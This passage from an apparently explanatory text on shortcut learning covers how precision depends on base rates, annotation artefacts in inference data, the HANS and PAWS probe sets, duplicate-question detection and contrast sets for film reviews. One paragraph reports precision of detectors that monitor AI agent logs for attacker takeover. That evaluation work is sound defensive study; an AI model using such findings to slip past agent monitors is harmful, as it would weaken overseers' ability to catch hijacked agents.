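Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect on financial data, where they could check every detection against an official record. Their detector looked for sudden price movements in stock-index futures as a sign that an economic announcement had come out. They ran it on three sets of candidate times. Precision was 100% on the set where every time was a real announcement, 91% where 82% were real, and 18.3% where about 10% were. Someone who predicted the last figure by averaging the first two would have expected 95.5%. The formula gave 17.7%, using a false-positive rate that the researchers derived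 from the detector's rule.

The perfect score on the first set doesn't measure false positives, because the set contained no negatives. When nearly all test examples are positive, precision is high at almost any false-positive rate.

Precision can change with the mix of negatives even when the base rate stays the same, so correcting for the base rate is not enough. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that check the record of an AI agent's actions for signs that an attacker has taken control. One detector ranked a random hijacked session above a random normal one 87.9% of the time. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was only 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. They then kept the attack rate at 2% and changed only the share of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that resemble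 attacks. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. Recall stayed the same, so the false-positive rate must have been about 3.3 times as high with the least favourable mix as with the most favourable.

Abbasi and colleagues also examined eleven published evaluations of similar detectors. In the test sets that mixed both classes, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the examples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The evaluations' precision figures therefore don't apply where attacks are rare.

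Medical researchers call this dependence on the mix of cases the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives a hypothetical example of a doctor who reads two studies of the same test for bacterial infection. One study compared patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 3%. The other tested the general population and found 72% and 8%. If about 10% of the doctor's own patients with respiratory symptoms have a bacterial infection, the doctor would expect a precision of 78% from the first study but only 50% from the second. Most errors come from borderline cases, and the first study had few of them because it compared people with obvious infections to people with problems such as a sore knee.

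Fawcett and Flach (2005) explain in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis* that a tester can change the base rate in the formula and keep t and f as they were if one class becomes more common while its members' characteristics stay the same. In an epidemic, for instance, more people are infected but the infection causes the same symptoms. Changing only the base rate can fail if a class consists of several sub-populations that grow at different rates. Their example is telephone fraud, where legitimate customers include businesses, teenagers and people who keep a phone only for emergencies.

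Harmless messages with and without "refund" are sub-populations of this kind. If the company sells more kettles of the same quality, complaints and other messages may both increase without otherwise changing, and the original rates still hold. If it introduces automatic refunds, nearly all the extra harmless messages contain "refund", so they both lower the base rate and raise the false-positive rate.

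### A cue and a genuine feature in one score

Few trained classifiers follow a cue alone. More often they combine it with some evidence about meaning, and whether a text crosses the threshold depends on the sum. Take the logit from the gradient example, z = uc + vg, and let c be 1 if a message contains "refund" and g be 1 if it is a complaint. Both are otherwise 0. Suppose training has produced the weights u = 3 for the cue and v = 2 for the genuine feature. There are then only four possible scores, and the threshold determines which groups the classifier flags:

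| Group | Score | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2.5 | Threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint, contains "refund" | 5 | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Complaint, no "refund" | 2 | flagged | missed | missed |
| Other message, contains "refund" | 3 | wrongly flagged | wrongly flagged | passed |
| Other message, no "refund" | 0 | passed | passed | passed |

The shortcut lowers only precision when the threshold is 1, because either feature is enough to classify a message as positive. It lowers only recall when the threshold is 4, because a message then needs both features. At 2.5, the classifier behaves exactly like the one-word rule and produces both false positives and false negatives.

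No threshold separates complaints from other messages here, because a harmless message with the cue scores 3 and a complaint without it scores 2. If the weights were swapped, with 2 for the cue and 3 for the genuine feature, any threshold between 2 and 3 would classify every message correctly. So a classifier can use a cue without making errors because of it, as long as the genuine feature outweighs the cue.

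Real features are noisier than this. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) analyses a model in which the cue and the genuine feature each vary around an average that depends on whether the feature is present. Suppose the cue averages +2 when present and −2 when absent, the genuine feature averages +1 when present and −1 when absent, and both have a standard deviation of 1. For texts where cue and label agree, the best linear classifier weights each value by the size of its average, so the score is twice the cue's value plus the genuine feature's value. The score has a standard deviation of √5, about 2.24, in every group.

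| Group | Average score | Flagged at threshold 0 | Flagged at threshold 6.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with cue | 5 | 98.7% | 22.6% |
| Positive, no cue | −3 | 9.0% | under 0.1% |
| Negative, with cue | 3 | 91.0% | 5.0% |
| Negative, no cue | −5 | 1.3% | under 0.1% |

On balanced data where 90% of positives and 60% of negatives have the cue, this classifier has a recall of 90% and a precision of 62% at a threshold of zero. Raising the threshold to 6.68 cuts the false-positive rate on negatives with the cue to 5% and raises precision to 87%, but recall drops to 20%. Shire and Kim found a similar tradeoff in practice. None of the three detectors they trained had, at any threshold, both strong overall detection and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on harmless prompts about security.

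### Why false positives are the more familiar failure

Several features of how people build and test classifiers make a shortcut's false positives easier to produce and find than its misses, though nothing in the formula itself makes false positives more likely than misses.

Shortcut cues tend to attach to the positive class. Complaints, attacks and toxic comments are narrow categories, often collected from a few sources, while the negative class is everything else. Having few positive examples also makes accidental cues more likely. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider an irrelevant feature that half the examples in each class have. The probability that it takes the same value in all n positive training examples is 2^(1−n), which is 1 in 512 for ten positives. Among 1,000 independent features of this sort, we would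 expect about two to take the same value in all ten positives by chance.

Many negatives can expose such a coincidence, because about half of them will have the feature too. They help much less if the cue is rare among negatives, as a copyright tag on a photograph may be. Hackstein and Bender tested this with medical images, using 100 positives and a cue that occurred in 90% of positives and 10% of negatives. Adding negatives at first raised the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue, but it fell again when negatives outnumbered positives by 30 to 1.

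Another reason is that most classifiers work on data where negatives outnumber positives. At a 5% base rate there are 19 negatives for each positive, so even a modest rise in the false-positive rate adds many false alarms. People also notice false alarms more readily than missed positives. Staff who read the complaints queue will see the misplaced thank-you notes, but they would have to read the general inbox to find the missed complaints.

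Hard negatives are also easy to write. A tester who suspects the word "refund" can write dozens of harmless sentences containing it in an afternoon. Testing recall is harder because it takes complaints that lack the word but still represent the many ways customers complain, and a tester may not think of the ways the classifier misses. So the large number of published false-positive failures partly reflects where researchers have looked. A training set can also lack easy negatives. Mussmann and colleagues found that classifiers trained on pairs of similar questions wrongly matched pairs of unrelated questions.

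### What a set of harmless texts can measure

A probe set with no positives can measure only a classifier's false-positive rate. Shire and Kim's set of 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks contains no attacks, so recall is undefined. Precision is uninformative because it is zero if the classifier flags any prompt.

Even the false-positive rate applies only to texts like those in the set. To estimate the rate in use, a tester also needs to know how common such texts are. Let h be the share of harmless texts in use that contain the cue, and let f₁ and f₀ be the false-positive rates on harmless texts with and without it:

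$$f = h f_1 + (1-h) f_0$$

The refund rule labels every message in a probe set of harmless messages containing the word "refund" as a complaint. Suppose 5% of the company's messages are complaints and the rule's recall is 90%. If 1% of harmless messages mention a refund, the rule's false-positive rate is 1% and its precision is 82.6%. If 60% of them do, precision is 7.3%, although the result on the probe set is the same.

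To estimate precision, a tester needs a sample of ordinary harmless texts and a separate estimate of recall. The base rate is usually uncertain, and *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates.

### Which class counts as positive

In a task with two classes, precision and recall depend on which class the tester calls positive. When the refund rule flags 60% of harmless messages, its recall for the class "other message" is 40%. On balanced data, the same errors give a precision of 60% for complaints. When the rule instead misses 70% of complaints, those complaints are labelled "other" and lower that label's precision to 57.6%. When sorting film reviews by sentiment, for example, neither class is the natural one to call positive, so a report of lost precision should name the class.

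Some benchmarks avoid this choice by counting both kinds of error. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for classifiers on shifted data, scores toxicity classifiers on comments that mention each of eight demographic identities. The score is the lowest true-positive or true-negative rate for any of these identities, so a classifier scores badly if it flags harmless comments that mention one of them or misses toxic ones.

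A shortcut can also lower recall if the cue is associated with the negative class. Suppose 80% of harmless messages contain "thanks" but only 10% of complaints do, and a classifier flags every message without the word. Its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 20%. If customers become more polite and 40% of complaints contain "thanks", recall falls to 60% while the false-positive rate stays at 20%. A probe set of complaints such as "Thanks for nothing, the kettle still leaks" would reveal this shortcut, whereas the classifier would get a perfect score on harmless messages containing "thanks".

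## Word overlap mistaken for entailment and paraphrase

Some classifiers take two sentences and predict how they relate. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), meaning that the second must be true if the first is. In paraphrase detection, the task is to decide whether the two sentences mean the same thing. In the standard training data for both tasks, positive pairs share more words than other pairs, so a classifier can use word overlap as a cue.

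### Clues in the hypothesis alone

Researchers first noticed a different weakness in the inference data: a classifier could often predict the label from only one of the two sentences. To build the widely used collections SNLI and MNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true given the premise (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. Entailment depends on both sentences, so this classifier should do no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time. It was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI.

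The researchers called the patterns behind this result "annotation artefacts" and traced them to the workers' habits. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so words such as "nobody" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction. Workers often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a reason or purpose, and entailed ones by replacing a specific word with a general one. The SNLI instructions may have encouraged these general words, because their example of an entailed hypothesis changed dogs in a field to animals outdoors. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in the dataset.

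Poliak and colleagues found in 2018 that on six of ten inference datasets, classifiers given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019).

A hypothesis-only baseline like this reveals cues in the data. To test whether classifiers that receive both sentences use these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of the three two-sentence classifiers they tested scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. This gap suggests that the classifier relies on the cues, though the hard examples may also be difficult for other reasons.

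*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) tested classifiers trained on whole pairs by deleting the premises from the test data. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet scored 35% to 36%, no better than always guessing the most common label, while an older type of network scored 45%. These scores don't rule out that the newer models rely on surface cues. An input with no premise is unlike anything in their training data, and they may give it the same label almost every time, whatever the hypothesis contains. Ravuru and Srivastava, whose edits kept both sentences in place, found that BERT did rely on most of the patterns they tested.

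Gururangan and colleagues also reported that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. With three classes of equal size, a rule that labels such pairs as entailment has a recall of only 8.8% but a precision of about 96%, so training would rarely penalise a classifier for using it.

### Three heuristics and the HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether classifiers had adopted rules of this kind. They defined three such rules, each a special case of the one before, and counted the MNLI training pairs that supported or contradicted each one.

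| Heuristic | Predict entailment if the hypothesis is | Example where the rule fails | MNLI pairs for | MNLI pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
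| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

The broadest rule is right for 89% of the MNLI pairs it applies to. Only 261 of the 392,702 training pairs are counterexamples, and about half of those have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can learn a second shortcut for those pairs, treating an unmatched negation as a sign of contradiction, and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

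McCoy and colleagues then built a probe set called HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the correct answer and five where it doesn't. They generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000, half of them entailed. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any role, so that a classifier couldn't find the answer by comparing how plausible the sentences were. HANS has only two labels, so they counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailed".

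They trained four classifiers on MNLI: DA, which ignores word order; ESIM, which processes words in sequence; SPINN, which uses a grammatical analysis of each sentence; and BERT. The table shows precision for the label "entailment", calculated from each classifier's published accuracies averaged over the three heuristics.

| Classifier | Accuracy on MNLI | Entailed HANS pairs correct (recall) | Non-entailed HANS pairs correct | Precision for "entailment" |
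|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 98.7% | 2.0% | 50.2% |
| ESIM | 77% | 99.0% | 1.3% | 50.1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 95.0% | 6.3% | 50.4% |
| BERT | 84% | 97.3% | 12.0% | 52.5% |

Recall is almost perfect, and nearly all the errors are false positives. BERT labels 88% of the non-entailed pairs as entailment. All four precision figures are close to the 50% base rate. The lexical overlap rule has a precision of exactly 50% here, compared with 89% on the MNLI pairs it applies to.

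HANS is hard for people too, but their errors didn't lean towards entailment. Crowd workers got 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs right, which gives a precision of about 77%. Three linguists averaged 97% overall.

BERT's accuracy also varied with the type of sentence pair. It recognised 39% of the non-entailed pairs built on a conjunction, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". It recognised none of the pairs that swapped subject and object, although earlier research had shown that BERT can keep track of a sentence's subject. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had this information but that MNLI provided too weak a training signal for using it. They also thought the architecture mattered, because SPINN, trained on the same data, did better than DA and ESIM on two of the heuristics.

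Later work supports the idea that BERT had the information it needed. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, found that BERT could separate entailed from non-entailed HANS pairs with a very high threshold for "entailment". Non-entailed pairs got high scores, but entailed pairs tended to get even higher ones.

BERT's overall accuracy on HANS varies between experiments. It works out at 54.7% from McCoy and colleagues' results, but Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) found 61.1% in *Mind the Trade-off*, and Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found 62.9%. On the lexical overlap pairs alone, the first two experiments differ by 17 points. A small improvement over a single published BERT score is therefore weak evidence that a repair works.

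### Repairing the overlap shortcut

The most direct fix is to add counterexamples to the training data. McCoy and colleagues added another 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the size of MNLI, which they generated from the HANS templates. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy stayed at about 84%.

A classifier could get that score by memorising 30 templates, so the researchers repeated the experiment with some templates left out of training. BERT often did well on the omitted templates. Its accuracy on non-entailed pairs with a relative clause attached to the subject rose from 1% to 93%, although its training included no examples of that template.

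When all the passive sentences in BERT's training data were entailed, it got 0% of the non-entailed passives right, and when all were non-entailed, it got 0% of the entailed ones right. The passive had in effect become a new cue for whichever label accompanied it in training. Gururangan and colleagues had warned of a similar problem with deleting examples. If a developer removes all contradictions that contain "no", the word will remain mostly in neutral and entailed pairs and become a cue for those labels. They suggested balancing artefacts across the labels instead.

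McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on another research group's sentences that contained comparisons such as "more nasty than" and used a different vocabulary. The added training pairs raised accuracy on short non-entailed examples from 28% to 73%, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

Other repairs use only the original training data. Utama and colleagues trained a weak classifier that receives only measures of word overlap, and a normal BERT classifier as a "teacher". They then trained a second BERT to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, after making those probabilities less confident wherever overlap alone was enough to find the answer. If p₁ to p_K are the teacher's probabilities for the K labels, and β is the probability that the weak classifier gives to the correct label, the new target for label j is

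$$\tilde p_j = \frac{p_j^{\,1-\beta}}{p_1^{\,1-\beta} + \dots + p_K^{\,1-\beta}}$$

Suppose the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 95% and the other two labels 3% and 2%, while the weak classifier gives the correct label 80%. The target for the correct label then falls from 95% to 51%. If the weak classifier gives the correct label almost no probability, as it would for a strong counterexample, the target hardly changes. This method raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1% and left MNLI accuracy at 84.3%.

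Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues looked for counterexamples without specifying the cue in advance. They trained a small classifier that ignores word order and collected the examples that it never learned, or learned and later got wrong. In MNLI as a whole, entailed pairs share more words than other pairs, but among these 63,390 "forgettable" examples, entailed pairs shared fewer. Training BERT a second time on these examples raised its HANS accuracy from 62.9% to 70.5% and lowered its MNLI accuracy by 1.3 points. A second round on the same number of random examples raised HANS accuracy only to 63.6%.

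### Scrambled questions

Word overlap is also a cue in paraphrase detection. Quora Question Pairs contains over 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, labeled as duplicates or non-duplicates. Most random pairs of questions have nothing in common, so its creators looked for non-duplicates among questions on related topics. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues measured overlap as the share of words in a pair that occur in both questions. It averaged 0.51 for duplicates and 0.34 for non-duplicates.

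Word overlap predicts whether two questions are labeled duplicates because people who ask different questions about the same subject usually choose at least some different words. Non-duplicates with exactly the same words are rare. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found only about 1,000 Quora pairs in which both questions used the same words, and 80% of those were paraphrases. That left about 200 non-paraphrases from which a classifier could learn that word order matters.

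PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. A program labelled each word in a sentence by its type, such as adjective or place name, and then swapped words of the same type. "Can a bad person become good?" became "Can a good person become bad?" The program kept a new sentence only if a language model rated it nearly as natural as the original. About 3% of the candidates passed, and the rest either had no valid swap or scored too low. People then corrected or rejected the remaining sentences, and five raters judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. The final set built from Quora questions has 12,665 pairs, of which 31.3% are paraphrases. A second set, built from Wikipedia, also includes sentences that the researchers machine-translated into German and back to obtain more paraphrases.

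BERT trained on the Quora pairs was far more accurate on other Quora pairs than on PAWS. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues report accuracies of 91.3% on Quora and 32.2% on PAWS, though the averages in their results table are 90.9% and 34.5%. Zhang and colleagues got 90.5% and 33.5%.

An accuracy of 34.5% is close to what a classifier would get by calling every pair a paraphrase. If 31.3% of the test pairs are paraphrases, precision at this accuracy can't exceed about 32%, and reaches that only with 100% recall. The classifier would then wrongly accept about 95% of the non-paraphrases. At the same accuracy, lower recall would mean fewer false positives but also lower precision.

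Changing the threshold would not have helped much on PAWS. Zhang and colleagues reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds. For a random ranking, this area roughly equals the share of pairs that are paraphrases. BERT's result fell from 96.3% on Quora pairs to 35.1% on PAWS, only a little above that share. On HANS, however, a high threshold could separate the classes.

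Training on counterexamples helped. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the Quora training data, BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose to 85.0% and its accuracy on Quora pairs stayed at 90.5%. A classifier that mostly ignores word order improved only from 29.0% to 30.0% on PAWS, because it can barely distinguish sentences that contain the same words in a different order.

About 8% of the researchers' training pairs were two identical sentences, because some annotators had corrected a scrambled sentence back to the original. The researchers kept these pairs to avoid teaching the opposite shortcut, since a classifier trained without them would give low similarity scores to identical sentences.

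The methods that used no new counterexamples achieved much less on PAWS. The second round of training on forgettable examples raised BERT's accuracy from 34.5% to 48.8%, and the softened targets of Utama and colleagues raised it from 34.3% to 39.8%. Both methods lowered accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs by about two points. Even 48.8% is well below the about 69% that a classifier would get by labeling every PAWS pair a non-paraphrase.

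### Every possible pair of questions

HANS and PAWS contain unusual sentences designed to defeat a particular rule. A website looking for duplicate questions must instead compare each new question with every earlier one, and nearly all of those pairs are unrelated. Mussmann and colleagues tested classifiers under these conditions.

The researchers divided the Quora questions into training, development and test groups, then formed every possible pair within each group. They counted two questions as duplicates if the existing labels linked them directly or through a chain of other duplicates, and counted all other pairs as negatives. The test group contained 8.5 billion pairs, of which 43,413 were duplicates, or about 1 in 190,000. Scoring billions of pairs would have taken too long, so the researchers scored all the pairs with similar wording, which are the most likely false positives, and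 estimated the rest from a random sample.

Researchers trained BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT on the original Quora pairs. On test pairs chosen in the same way as the training data, the best classifier reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 80.2%. On all pairs, with each classifier's threshold set to find 20% of the duplicates, precision was between 1.7% and 3.5%. Average precision, which summarises precision over the whole range of recall, was 2.4% at best.

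Some of the apparent false positives might have been real duplicates that nobody had labelled, so the researchers checked a sample by hand. They used the best single training run, which had a precision of 8.2% at 20% recall on the development data. Of 50 apparent false positives with similar wording, 72% were real errors, as were 92% of 50 from the remaining pairs. Correcting for the unlabelled duplicates raised the estimated precision only to 9.5%.

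Many of the errors don't fit the overlap shortcut. In one, the classifier matched a question about seasonal affective disorder with one about puberty. In another, it matched a question about life in the year 10,000 with one about new banknotes. These pairs share few words, so an overlap rule would probably have rejected them. The original training data contained hardly any unrelated pairs, and training had not penalised the classifier for accepting them.

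Both the base rate and these missing negatives lower precision, and we can use the experiment to separate their effects. BERT's 3.0% precision at 20% recall implies about 34 false positives per million negatives. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the same error rates would give a precision of 99.98%, so the drop to 3.0% is due to the base rate. Whether BERT can do better than 34 per million depends on its training data. The researchers retrained their classifiers on different data and tested them on the same pairs, so the base rate can't explain any difference between the rows below. We calculated the false-positive column from their precision figures.

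| Classifier | Training pairs | Precision at 20% recall | False positives per million negatives | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, reading both questions together | original Quora pairs | 3.0% | 34 | 2.4% |
| BERT, reading both questions together | most similar pairs | 4.6% | 22 | 1.9% |
| BERT, reading both questions together | actively chosen pairs | 23.6% | 3.4 | 8.9% |
| BERT, reading both questions together | random duplicates and random non-duplicates | 29.0% | 2.6 | 16.4% |
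| BERT, comparing separate summaries | original Quora pairs | 29.3% | 2.5 | 15.4% |
| BERT, comparing separate summaries | random duplicates and random non-duplicates | 35.1% | 1.9 | 19.0% |
| BERT, comparing separate summaries | most similar pairs | 49.2% | 1.1 | 25.1% |
| BERT, comparing separate summaries | actively chosen pairs | 60.2% | 0.7 | 32.5% |

For the ordinary BERT classifier in the first four rows, training on random duplicates and non-duplicates cut the false-positive rate by a factor of about 13. The original data already contained every known duplicate in the training group, so a shortage of duplicates can't explain the improvement. The most similar pairs helped little, probably because they, like the original data, lack unrelated questions. Anyone with a set of labelled duplicates can easily apply this fix, since two randomly chosen questions are almost always non-duplicates.

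The models in the last four rows use a different design, which turns each question into a list of numbers separately and then measures how similar the two lists are. This change alone raised average precision from 2.4% to 15.4% on the original data, perhaps because unrelated questions get dissimilar lists even without training on such pairs. Changing the data then raised it to 32.5%, so the often-quoted rise from 2.4% to 32.5% reflects both changes.

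"Actively chosen" refers to active learning, in which the current classifier helps decide which examples people should label next. The researchers began with the 2,048 pairs that an untrained version of the second design rated as most similar. In each of nine further rounds, they trained the classifier, found unlabelled pairs to which it gave a probability close to 50%, and added them with their labels. Comparing separate lists of numbers made the search practical, because a computer can find similar lists quickly without scoring all 38 billion training pairs. The final set had 232,100 pairs, slightly fewer than the original training data. The labels came from existing data, so this simulation didn't test how well human annotators would handle so many borderline cases.

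In a second manual check, only 32% of the final classifier's apparent errors on similar-looking pairs were real errors. Correcting for this raised its estimated precision on the development data from 55.1% to 79.3% at 20% recall.

The researchers repeated the experiment with WikiQA, where the task is to decide whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question. When trained on the original data, the ordinary BERT design had an average precision of 2.4% on all pairs, and the second design had 2.2%. The second design reached 20.1% when trained on actively chosen data. Changing the design did not help here, so the whole gain came from the data.

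### Newer language models

The classifiers above date from 2021 or earlier. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, gave HANS pairs to general-purpose language models, with instructions but no further training. Half of the pairs were entailed, so precision for "entailment" follows from the published accuracies:

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
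|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 78% | 83% |
| Gemini-Pro | 97% | 63% | 60% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 13 billion parameters | 63% | 51% | 49% |

GPT-4 no longer confused who had paid whom, but it still labeled 26.5% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs as entailment. The Llama model mislabeled 94% of them, about the same share as BERT had in 2019. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, its accuracy rose from 80.0% to 94.0% on non-entailed constituent pairs but fell from 73.5% to 61.3% on non-entailed subsequence pairs.

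Adding three worked examples from MNLI to the instructions made some models much less accurate on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 38.7%, and the largest Llama 2 model's fell from 40.7% to 3.6%. Both models also answered "entailment" for more of the entailed pairs, so the examples had shifted them towards that answer.

More recent scores on HANS reach almost 100%, but they come from models trained on similar material. In *C2PO*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family to prefer sound reasoning over reasoning that relies on a shortcut. It scored 99.6% on HANS, which was also one of the sources of its training data. The result therefore resembles the 100% that BERT reached after McCoy and colleagues added pairs from the same templates. The training method also mattered, since the same model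 scored only 51.2% when trained with direct preference optimisation, a standard technique.

HANS has been public since 2019, so a newer model may have been trained on its sentences or templates. A fairer test would use new templates and report results for entailed and non-entailed pairs separately. The DeepSeek model is also far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so its score is not evidence of how those systems handle word overlap.

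## Film reviews and the contrast-set method

HANS and PAWS each test one rule that researchers had already identified. Film reviews contain hundreds of cues that a classifier could use, too many to write a separate test for each. The contrast-set method therefore starts from real test examples instead of a suspected rule. People edit each example slightly, usually so that its correct label changes, and check whether the classifier's answer changes too.

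### Words that go with praise without expressing it

In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a logistic regression classifier to sort sentences from film reviews by sentiment and looked at the weight it gave each word. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" had large positive weights, but so did "Spielberg", because many of Steven Spielberg's films get good reviews. "Seagal", the surname of an actor known for martial-arts films, had a more negative weight than "failure". If Spielberg made a bad film, this classifier would tend to label its reviews positive, which would lower precision for the positive class.

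Ordinary nouns can work the same way. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "performances", which reviewers often use when praising actors. A classifier that relies on the word may label "lackluster performances" positive. To see how a neutral word gets this influence, the researchers selected Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "movie" was negative, then trained RoBERTa on them. Before training, the words that RoBERTa represented most similarly to "movie" included "film" and "music". Afterwards, they included "flawed" and "disappointing". "Film", which the researchers had not tied to a label, showed almost no such change.

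Even words with hardly any content can predict sentiment. Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, reduced reviews from the film website IMDb to words such as "and", "of" and "the", and shuffled them. BERT trained on these shuffled words classified 68.7% of test reviews correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The words therefore carry a cue, but BERT trained on whole reviews seems to have relied on it only mildly, since it scored 57.7% when tested on the shuffled words. The model trained on whole reviews classified 94.2% of whole IMDb reviews correctly, 82.1% of reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes and 71.2% of tweets. Tweets differ from film reviews in many ways, so cues can explain only some of the drop in accuracy on tweets.

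### Pivots and their neighbours

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, call the original test example the pivot. Suppose we could collect every text that differs only a little from the pivot x and give each one its correct label. This collection is what they call the local decision boundary:

$$B(x) = \{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}$$

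Here x′ is a neighbouring text, y′ is its correct label, d is the distance between two texts and ε is the largest distance allowed. A contrast set is any sample from this collection, usually one in which most labels differ from the pivot's. In practice, experts on the task decide what counts as a small but meaningful edit instead of calculating d.

Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which the classifier labels every item correctly, including the pivot. The measure gets stricter as sets grow. Random guessing between two labels would get 25% of two-item sets entirely right but only about 3% of five-item sets, so consistency figures can be compared only between sets of similar size.

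Contrast sets differ from adversarial examples, which people make to change a model's answer while the correct label stays the same. Gardner and colleagues advise against consulting a model while writing the edits, because the set would then reflect that model's weaknesses.

In one published pair, the original is a negative review by someone who had high hopes for a film despite a bad review in the newspaper. The editor made it positive by changing "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy". Both versions keep the word "bad", which describes the newspaper's opinion of the film, not the reviewer's. A classifier that treats "bad" as a sign of a negative review could classify the original correctly and misclassify the edited version.

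### One review worked through

A simple classifier might score an invented one-sentence review by adding up word weights: +2 for "Spielberg", −3 for "Seagal", +1 for "performances", +1 for "moving", −1 for "wooden", −1 for "fails" and 0 for every other word. It labels the review "positive" if the total is above zero.

| Version | Correct label | Score | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot: "Spielberg draws moving performances from his cast." | positive | 4 | positive (right) |
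| "Spielberg draws wooden performances from his cast." | negative | 2 | positive (wrong) |
| "Spielberg fails to draw moving performances from his cast." | negative | 3 | positive (wrong) |
| "Seagal draws moving performances from his cast." | positive | −1 | negative (wrong) |
| "Seagal draws wooden performances from his cast." | negative | −3 | negative (right) |

Changing "moving" to "wooden" lowers the score from 4 to 2, but the cues keep it above zero. The classifier's accuracy over the five versions is 40%, and the set counts as a failure for consistency. An ordinary test set of mostly reviews like those in the first and last rows would hide these errors.

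### BERT on the edited reviews

Gardner and colleagues edited each of 488 IMDb reviews once, changing the text so that the correct label reversed. BERT, which they trained on unedited reviews, labelled 93.8% of the originals and 84.2% of the edited reviews correctly, and its consistency was 77.8%.

BERT misclassified 6.2% of the original reviews and 15.8% of the edited ones. These rates add up to 22.0%, almost exactly the 22.2% of pairs with at least one error, so BERT can hardly ever have been wrong on both versions of the same review. Because the two versions have opposite labels, being wrong on exactly one means giving the same answer to both. BERT therefore gave the same answer to both versions in more than a fifth of the pairs, even though the edit had reversed the opinion.

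People classified the edited reviews about as well as the originals. Researchers judging edits they had not written correctly labeled 94.3% of a sample of originals and 93.9% of the edited versions.

Gardner and colleagues also built contrast sets for nine other datasets, and scores fell on all of them, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. Film reviews were among the easier cases. One of the hardest was deciding whether a phrase such as "with great urgency" belongs to the verb or the noun before it. A good parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of pairs.

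A low score on a contrast set shows that a classifier makes mistakes on slightly edited versions of real examples, but not which cue causes them. A high score is weaker evidence, because the editors write only a few of the possible edits and the classifier may fail on the rest.

### Training on edited reviews

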